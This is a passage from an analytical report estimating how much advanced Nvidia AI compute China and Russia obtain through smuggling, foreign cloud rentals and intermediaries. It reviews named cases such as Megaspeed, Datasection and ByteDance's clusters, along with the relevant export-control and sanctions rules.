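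In *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a larger mismatch further up the supply chain, where China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and an import from Taiwan in China's.

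The gap may include legal trade, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits a machine full of advanced AI chips and is far too much for an ordinary server. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States. They estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

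Licensed sales probably explain little of the $11 billion. The H200s that Washington approved for China have to be exported from the United States, and Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. At the prices in the big smuggling cases, $11 billion would buy between 610,000 and 730,000 H100e. But smuggled hardware can cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, and if the declared values include that markup, the quantity could be as low as 300,000, which would still be a large amount for one year.

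SemiAnalysis also used its own supply-chain data to compare the chips leaving factories with the data centres it could find outside China, and concluded that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the electricity the chips need, so converting them to computing power depends on the chip model. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers would need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 2 million H100e, or closer to 1 million if most of the chips were older H100s.

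That is well above Epoch AI's median, though it also covers most of an additional year. The method works by subtraction, so it cannot distinguish a chip in China from one in a warehouse or in a data centre that SemiAnalysis has failed to find.

### Rented chips

The usual starting point for rental is ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria listed known and reported clusters, gave each a range of possible sizes, and scaled up the total to allow for unreported clusters. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, operated by the American company Oracle and used by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. The number of chips in some smaller clusters is public. The estimate also includes data centres in America and Europe, so it is not limited to swing states, or even to third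 countries.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is the sum of rentals reported by journalists and companies. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, and removing what the leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million. Sorting the smaller buyers further leaves about 9 million available to rent.

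The upper bound is as high as 9 million because public data on chip sales can rule out so little, and nobody thinks China rents that many. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. But the lower bound counts only reported rentals, so any unreported contracts would make the true figure higher.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft published a newer analysis in December 2026 that distinguishes six routes by which China gets AI compute. According to Rogelberg, the center found that most of China's remote access to American chips runs through third countries and about 13 percent through data centres in the United States. That 13 percent is a share of the American chips China rents, and would be about 5 percent of all the compute Chinese companies use if ChinaTalk's count is right.

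ByteDance accounts for most of the American share. The Center's central estimate is that by the end of 2026 the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips (about 150,000 H100e) from US providers, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips (25,000 to 500,000 H100e). Some of these chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI development, because ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business.

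These figures imply that China had remote access to about 1.15 million H100e of American chips if ByteDance's 150,000 H100e made up the entire 13 percent, or about 2.3 million if they made up just over half of it. Both totals assume that the percentage and the chip count refer to the same date. They suggest that rental in late 2026 was at least as large as ChinaTalk's spring estimate, and possibly twice as large.

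SemiAnalysis appears to think the American part is bigger. According to Rogelberg, it projects that Chinese investment in using US data-centre compute will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, even 200,000 chips would cost less than $7 billion. The projection and the Center's range could both be right if the projection includes buildings, electricity and several years of rent, but if it covers only chips, one of them is badly wrong.

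SemiAnalysis forecasts that the big Chinese cloud companies will double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, which is growth of about 26 percent a year and slow for this industry. If the forecast refers to leased space or electricity, computing power would grow faster, because each new generation of chips does more with the same space and electricity.

### The estimates in one unit

The table gives these figures in H100e. An asterisk marks figures roughly converted from money, electricity or a number of chips, using the ratios above. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure.

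| Source | What it measures | Central figure (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Publicly alleged cases through 2025 | 282,000 | none given |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Kondi | Chips in procurement and shipping records, 2023 to January 2026 | about 500* | none given |
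| Juniewicz | Malaysia–China customs gap, 2024–25 | 200,000* | none given |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspicious server imports in 2026 | none given | 300,000 to 730,000* |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted chips in China by late 2026 | none given | 1 to 2 million* |
| ChinaTalk | Rented, all locations | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | Rented, all locations | near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
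| Rogelberg, citing the Center for Technology and Statecraft | ByteDance's rentals in the US by the end of 2026 | 150,000* | 25,000 to 500,000* |

The rows cannot be added together because some of them overlap. The customs figures cover part of the smuggling that the models estimate, and the American rentals are part of total rentals. Also, not every smuggled chip passes through a third country. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States itself is the largest source of re-exported chips.

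### Counting the same chip twice

Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e rented abroad gives about 1.7 million H100e. This sum may count some chips twice. Epoch AI leaves out chips that stay abroad, so the two estimates should not overlap, but it is often unclear whether a chip stayed abroad.

Adding estimates of rented and smuggled chips can count some chips twice, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Grunewald describes the company as both a landlord and a suspected smuggler. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but could not locate the other 50,000. If one analyst counts all 136,000 chips as rented and another counts the missing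 50,000 as smuggled, adding their figures gives 186,000 chips, 50,000 too many.

Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If they are right, the missing 111,000 H100e should be counted as rented or stored rather than smuggled.

Correcting that one case would lower the estimate by more than the case's own chips, because the smuggling model multiplies its known cases to account for undiscovered ones. In the rough sum above, half of Megaspeed's missing chips, or 55,000 H100e, became nearly 180,000 after the discount for mistakes and the division by a quarter. Removing them lowers the total from about 610,000 to about 430,000. ChinaTalk's rental count also has a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, so a single misclassified data centre can inflate both estimates.

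The same problem would arise if a smuggler diverted servers from their declared buyer to a data centre in, for example, Thailand, and a Chinese company rented them there. They would count as diverted in one study and rented in another. This probably didn't happen to many of the Supermicro servers. Thailand, where the buyer reportedly was, has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Grunewald points out that these servers alone would need over 100 megawatts. Prosecutors also say the buyer could not have stored or used most of what it ordered.

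Companies can also rent computing power inside China. According to Chinese financing filings, the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers there, though the company disputes the filings. Someone who saw only the rental contract might count those chips as remote access, although they must have been smuggled in.

Newer evidence could also raise the smuggling total. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her. That would be more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025, though it is unclear how many of them were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

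### How much of China's compute this is

Double counting matters less because the ranges are already so wide. ChinaTalk puts China's legally imported chips at about 460,000 H100e and its domestically made ones at about 904,000, based largely on company reports. With those figures as the base, smuggling and rental together would make up about 40 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies at the lowest plausible estimates and about 55 percent at the central ones. Using King's lower figure for rental gives Grunewald's "almost half".

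The estimates show that these routes are more than marginal, but they are too imprecise to show whether a particular rule has worked. A one-third fall in smuggling would be too small to detect given the width of Epoch AI's range.

ChinaTalk also tried to check the total from the demand side. In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e, and the two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. Their agreement is better evidence than the agreement among the smuggling models. But Corvino concedes that his method involves more guesswork, and that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A matching total also doesn't show how the compute is split between smuggled, rented and domestic chips.

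The split between smuggled and rented chips affects what a new rule can do, because smuggled chips are already in China and only access to rented ones can be cut off. If 13 percent of the rented compute is in the United States, about 890,000 H100e are in third countries, compared with about 2 million in China. That is about 44 H100e in third countries for every 100 in China, close to the toy model's ratio of 40 to 100.

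Rented chips may also be more useful than the same number of smuggled chips. In 2024 one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time. The cases from 2025 are much bigger, but Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips if something broke. Rented chips more often come in large working clusters with a provider to maintain them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken for a cluster in one building, because the constant traffic is between the chips, not between the cluster and Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

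## Documented cases of Chinese organisations using chips abroad

Most of what the public knows about individual deals comes from newspaper investigations and cloud companies' investor filings. Nearly all were rentals, which required no licence under US law when the parties signed (BIS has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026). The Singapore company Megaspeed is a separate case because investigators suspect it of sending chips into China.

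Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal story that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. Carrying training data by hand avoids sending it over a slow connection. Chinese rules on taking user data abroad still apply, but much training data is not about users.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

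The Wall Street Journal traced the chips in a Jakarta cluster from Nvidia to their final user, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds them into servers. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks of these servers for about $100 million, but only after Aivres had found a customer to use them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so INF Tech can use 2,304. The servers had reached Jakarta by October 2025.

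Lawyers considered the whole chain legal. INF Tech would have needed a licence to buy the racks itself because its headquarters are in Shanghai, but Indosat did not need one. Neither company was on the Entity List.

The deal still attracted suspicion because of two connections. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over military supercomputing, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Fudan University in Shanghai reportedly sent representatives to the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed the contract. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks. The deal was legal because the chips stayed in Jakarta, and PC Gamer is mistaken in writing that they went to China.

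### Tencent and Datasection

Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, access to 15,000 B200 chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider listed on the Tokyo stock exchange. Datasection's own filings describe the deal rather differently.

Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) covers 5,000 B200s in Osaka. In December 2025 Datasection announced the purchase of 10,000 B300s, a newer model, for a second data centre in Sydney. In May 2026 it disclosed that the Osaka customer had also asked for better chips and that the company was buying 5,080 B300s for that site, so both sites are to run on B300s.

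The contract values match Tan's figure. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), which retells a Financial Times investigation, puts the contracts at $406 million for Osaka and $800 million for Sydney, each over three years. That is about $3 per chip per hour at both sites. But the customer may not have all 15,000 chips, since Wccftech quotes the Financial Times as saying the contracts cover "a significant portion" of them.

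The newspaper identified Tencent through interviews with unnamed people. Datasection's filings mention only "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", and the contracts go through a Tokyo intermediary called NowNaw. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Tencent said its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal". Ishihara said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had both approved the use of the chips, and an Nvidia spokesperson said the export rules allowed such clouds "by design".

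It is less certain whether Tencent has had much use of the Osaka chips. In December 2025 the press reported that thousands of them were already running there, but five months later Datasection was still aiming to begin operations under that order "as early as possible". Counts of rented chips based on announcements may therefore include some of them a year early.

Datasection kept the right to cancel if the rules between the United States and China tightened. Ishihara was relaxed about this because he expected to find another customer after a pause of perhaps a week. If he is right, a provider that cuts off a Chinese tenant while chips are scarce loses little, and most of the harm falls on the tenant.

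### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance rents chips in Norway as well as in Malaysia and the United States. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale, a British cloud company, supplies the chips from a Norwegian data centre to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for a US share listing, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. A provider that checked only its customer's address would have found a Singapore company, whereas a seller of the same chips would have had to look up the parent in Beijing.

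The plan in Malaysia is far bigger. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), citing a March Wall Street Journal report, reports that ByteDance is working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200s. Aivres, the server maker in the Jakarta deal, also supplies these systems, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. The headline implies the chips are already in use, but the Journal's sources described a plan.

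Much less is public about Alibaba. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied on" Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. MEXC, citing unnamed people, says Tencent also trains models outside China. None of these reports links a particular model to a particular cluster.

### Moonshot and the BIS review

That missing connection matters most for Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Stanciuc reports that the model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then published a post accusing Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

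A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began a review, drawing up one list of countries with black markets that move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list covered remote use even though that broke no rule. Commerce had earlier shelved a draft rule that would have limited sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

Kimi K3 is much weaker evidence of renting than the lease in Jakarta, because there is no named provider or number of chips. Stanciuc concludes that the model showed Chinese firms reaching Blackwell chips by completely legal means, but this does not follow, because a benchmark score cannot show where a developer trained its model. Moonshot might have used smuggled chips, Chinese chips or distillation instead of a foreign lease. The White House official alleged smuggling as well as rental.

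### How typical the cases are

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Value | How it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells | about $100 million (servers) | Wall Street Journal investigation |
| Tencent (unconfirmed) | Datasection, Osaka | 5,080 B300s, originally 5,000 B200s | $406 million over three years | Company filings; unnamed sources for the customer |
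| Tencent (unconfirmed) | Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | $800 million over three years | Company filings; unnamed sources for the customer |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | over 2,000 B200s | 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue | Filings for a share listing |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s, planned | over $2.5 billion (hardware) | Unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal |
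| Moonshot | Unnamed, Thailand | unknown | unknown | White House accusation |

The cases show that Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad and suggest how large one deal can be, but they are a poor sample of such deals. Datasection and Nscale had to publish documents for investors, while a private company renting out chips in Malaysia has no such duty. Reporters also have more reason to investigate a deal that involves a famous customer or the newest chips than a lease of older ones. The five clusters with known sizes would supply about 126,000 H100e, two thirds of it from the Malaysian plan. That total is roughly an eighth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented compute.

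Three of the five clusters are in Japan, Australia and Norway. These countries are American allies, not swing states, so limits on chip exports to swing states alone would not have affected these clusters.

### How much training the clusters allow

The number of operations a cluster can perform in a training run is

chips × speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. For INF Tech's 2,304 chips, at the B200's rate of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40 percent utilisation and 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the result is

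2,304 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The speed roughly agrees with Datasection's rating of its original 5,000 B200s at over 100 exaFLOPS, or 10²⁰ operations per second. That is 20,000 trillion per chip, but for 4-bit arithmetic. Halving it removes the usual allowance for skipped zeros, and dividing by four converts it to 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves 2,500 trillion, about a tenth more than the rate used here. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent when it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Poor engineering could lower utilisation to 30 percent, while training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double the output. The 90 days are a convention, because a tenant with a three-year lease can train for longer.

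On the same assumptions, the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3 come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The B300 is about as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic.

| Cluster | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| Datasection, Sydney and Osaka | 15,080 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 26 |
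| Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 63 |

The row that combines Sydney and Osaka overstates what Tencent could do with one large model, because thousands of kilometres of cable would badly slow the exchange of results between the chips. The Sydney figure is the better guide for that case.

The gap between these clusters and the frontier depends on the date. A run on 100,000 H100s, the largest scale in use in the US at the start of 2025, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The leading laboratories do not publish current figures. If their training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 are around 7 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 400 times what INF Tech's cluster could do in 90 days.

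Tan's remark that INF Tech's cluster was only enough for fine-tuning is therefore true of frontier American models, but not of less advanced ones. The cluster could repeat all of V3's training in about three weeks. In 90 days it could perform nearly as many operations as it took to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. At Tencent's price of $3 per chip-hour, the 90 days would cost about $15 million. Training methods have improved since 2023, so the same number of operations should now produce a better model. This is not evidence that INF Tech trained a model from scratch, and a company working on finance and health may well prefer to adapt an existing one.

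Tan also uses INF Tech to question whether single renters matter much. The argument depends heavily on that example, since INF Tech's cluster is among the smallest of those with known sizes. If Aolani puts all 36,000 chips on one site, ByteDance could perform about four fifths as many operations as the largest American training runs of early 2025. ByteDance would then be a year or two behind, the sort of lag at which Harithas thought a Chinese laboratory could still compete.

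### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. The dispute is over whether its other chips, including the roughly 50,000 that Nvidia could not find at first, stayed in Southeast Asia.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the US government's account on 16 November 2026. They said Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean law enforcement officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not allege any.

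EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. It attributes the pause in Commerce's inquiry to a Justice Department request, while Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. A pause requested by prosecutors would be routine, but one requested by Nvidia would raise doubts about how firmly BIS enforces its rules. The joint statement is consistent with a request from prosecutors but does not rule out one from Nvidia.

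Investigators are also looking at who owns Megaspeed. Kondi counts $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported by the company between 2022 and 2025, and describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, anyone selling it AI chips needed a licence from November 2023 on. Finding every chip in a Malaysian warehouse would clear Megaspeed of smuggling them, but the sales could still have been illegal.

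Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local law. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes the company calling its activities "lawful business".

On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), suppliers need a licence to supply the companies with anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that diversion had taken place. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that both the American and the Singaporean investigations are still open.

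Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would even block chip sales, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made. This matches the worldwide scope BIS kept when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, so McGuire's concern probably applies only to less advanced equipment, if it applies at all.

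The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It can deter other suppliers, but it does not remove the chips the company already holds.

### Military users

A 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, carried in VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. It found Chinese customers reaching Amazon's cloud through Chinese middlemen, and in several cases Reuters did not know who the provider was. Tan gives the same number but writes that the services were "in third-party countries", which Reuters did not say.

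Most of the orders on Reuters' full list were small. Three of the eleven organisations wanted to use AI models rather than chips. A state-backed chip design centre, for instance, spent 600,000 yuan (about $84,000) on an Amazon account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan for access to A100 and H100 servers. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an account that was supposed to give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, though Amazon said that most of the money went on training courses and that no restricted chips were involved. The largest of these sums would rent a single chip for about three years at Tencent's price. The list also includes a carmaker, a coal research institute and an academic database. Some of the purchases may never have gone ahead.

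The University of Science and Technology of China is the closest thing in the Reuters documents to a large military customer. In March 2024 its institute in Suzhou asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in 90 days, close to the number used to train DeepSeek V3. Two months later the United States put the university on the Entity List, citing quantum technology that could help the Chinese military and involvement in China's nuclear programme. But the institute gave no purpose for the servers, and the contract went to a computing centre in Hefei, the university's home city, so the chips may well have been in China.

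Procurement records provide better evidence of buyers with defence ties, but they concern chips installed in China. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* details some of the purchases behind Kondi's count of 56 restricted chips. A state institute for communications technology bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two data-centre chips and ten gaming cards to control container terminals remotely. C4ADS flagged the university because it has supplied a state-owned defence manufacturer's ship design institute. Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server for "smart classrooms", which raises concerns about surveillance of ethnic minorities rather than war.

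In each of these cases, the stated purpose is civilian and the military link is to the institution. A university that works with a shipbuilder also runs ordinary courses and laboratories, and it is unclear from a contract for four chips which of these activities will use the hardware. Buyers write the tender documents themselves, so they may understate military uses.

3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* recounts a Reuters investigation that found a more direct link. Four universities bought Supermicro servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, and two of them are known for doing research for the People's Liberation Army. One buyer, the Harbin Institute of Technology, specialises in missiles, satellites and robotics. These were also purchases, so a ban on renting would not have stopped them.

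All the named customers with known clusters abroad are commercial companies, and none of these reports shows a Chinese military organisation renting chips in a third country. This is not very surprising, because a missile laboratory has good reason to keep its data off machines that a foreign company runs and that American intelligence might be able to watch. The small clusters in the procurement records would also be enough for many specialised military models.

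The military can also benefit without renting anything, by adopting a commercial model that a company trained on rented chips. Checking the provider's customers for military ties will not detect this use, because the customer is a genuine commercial company. A company's denial does not settle the matter permanently either. Tom's Hardware notes the argument that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. The military case for restricting rentals therefore depends mainly on what commercial developers can train abroad, and much less on the few defence-linked institutions in the tender documents.

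## What trade and sanctions records show about Russia

US rules put Russia in the same group of arms-embargoed countries as China, Country Group D:5. The documented Russian deals are purchases of hardware, often through trading companies, while most of the known Chinese deals abroad are rentals of computing power by commercial companies. Investigators found most of the Russian purchases in customs records.

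### What Russia may not buy or rent

The United States restricted Russia's access to advanced semiconductors after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, several months before its first AI chip controls on China. The controls on Russia are also broader. They are meant to hold back weapons production in general, so they cover a lot of ordinary electronics that a Chinese company can buy freely. The EU, Britain and Japan have similar controls. BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, but only for China and Macau.

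Until November 2026, US export controls left Russian companies as free as Chinese ones to rent chips abroad, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But Russia is also under economic sanctions, which restrict services as well as goods.

The main US restriction on computing services to Russia dates from 12 June 2024. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, banned the supply of IT consultancy and design services to anyone located in Russia. It also banned IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. The ban applies to US persons anywhere and to anyone supplying the services from the United States. It took effect that September, according to Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls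 Intensify Pressure on Russia* (2024), which lists supply chain management and customer relationship programs among the enterprise software.

The cloud clause is tied to the listed software, so it does not clearly cover renting bare chips to train a language model. Helping the customer set up the cluster might be covered, since Orrick describes IT consultancy as technical expertise in using software, hardware or an entire computer system. Full US blocking sanctions bar American providers from dealing with some Russian customers at all. Sberbank (Sber), Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers, has been under them since April 2022.

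The EU went further in its 19th sanctions package, announced on 23 October 2025 in the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025). According to a legal summary, *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), the package restricts computing services for the Russian government and Russian entities. These services include access to AI models, to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them, and to high-performance computing, with graphics processors mentioned explicitly. The restrictions cover the kind of rental that the Treasury text may not cover. However, EU sanctions bind EU companies and business done in the EU, so they generally do not apply to a provider in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur.

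| Measure | Who must comply | Customers covered | Does it cover renting AI chips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury determination, June 2024 | US persons, and anyone supplying from the US | Anyone located in Russia | Not clearly; its cloud clause covers listed business and design software |
| EU 19th package, October 2025 | EU persons | The Russian government and Russian entities | Yes |
| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026 | Anyone supplying chips under US rules to a data centre abroad, or changing their use there | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes, above a threshold |

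None of the three measures clearly forbids a Malaysian company with no American or European staff from renting a small cluster to a Russian firm.

### Servers from India

The largest documented shipment of AI servers to Russia went through India. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, analysed records from two trade-tracking firms for Bloomberg. They found that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The 998 servers for which specifications were available contained H100s.

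Each of these servers holds eight AI chips, so the 998 contained about 8,000 H100s. The other 113 servers may have had Nvidia or AMD processors, and would bring the total to around 9,000 H100 equivalents.

The servers sold for an average of $260,000 each and about $300 million in total, according to TechSpot. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S. LLC, bought them. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules, though American law requires a licence to re-export such servers to Russia from any country. This difference in law is a large part of the enforcement problem, because Indian customs had no reason of its own to stop the goods.

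A single cluster of all 998 servers could have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. But trading companies buy goods to resell, and an export record that stops at the trading company does not show whether the servers went to one AI developer, to dozens of banks and factories, or to weapons designers.

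### Three hundred sellers

In December 2026, the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an analysis of Russian purchases of Nvidia products since February 2022. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that more than 300 companies supplied the goods, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most of the products were on US or EU sanctions lists. A Latvian account of the same investigation, nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas*, reports that the products were generally already on those lists when the sellers exported them, and that Chinese suppliers were especially prominent.

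Yle's total covers nearly five years but is much smaller than the $300 million value of Shreya's servers over five months. Yle probably counted only goods that customs forms described as Nvidia products, which would leave out a Dell server with Nvidia chips inside. Its total is therefore probably a minimum, and a poor measure of how much AI computing power Russia has.

*At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) notes that most of these companies exported only once. The average is about $360,000 per company, not much more than the price of one of Shreya's servers. Adding a company to the Entity List has little effect if it has already made its only shipment.

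Some of the goods also passed through the EU. Luminor, a logistics company near Helsinki, sent Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive is charged with violating sanctions, which he denies. The records list another Finnish firm, Finnlife, as the shipping agent for a consignment of Nvidia computer equipment sent from Turkey to Mayak. Finnlife's owner told Yle that EU customs had cleared all its cargo and that the goods were not on sanctions lists. A policy aimed only at swing states would not have covered either company.

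Morales reports that Nvidia's Jetson chips have turned up in the wreckage of Russian weapons used against Ukraine. A Jetson is a small computer for robots and drones, far weaker than a data-centre chip. Nvidia advertises the best model in its Orin series at 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is about 1,100 TPP once the allowance for skipped zeros is removed. That is well below the main threshold for AI chips, which is 4,800. A Jetson works inside the drone, so neither a ban on renting nor a limit on large data centres in the Gulf would affect it.

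### Malaysia and Hong Kong

More recent evidence covers the newest data-centre chips but consists mainly of advertisements. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, identifies several Chinese firms that offer Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on Telegram. One of them, Foshan Runli Technology (Runli Tech), has posted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips since November 2025.

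On 12 October 2026 Runli Tech offered 80 servers with B300 chips. It said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to send them to Hong Kong, then to Russia or another country. At eight chips per server, this would be 640 B300s, or roughly 1,500 H100e. Another post that day offered two servers with H200s, with Russian customs clearance and a full set of documents. In July the company had advertised rugged laptops with Nvidia gaming cards for "military and special projects".

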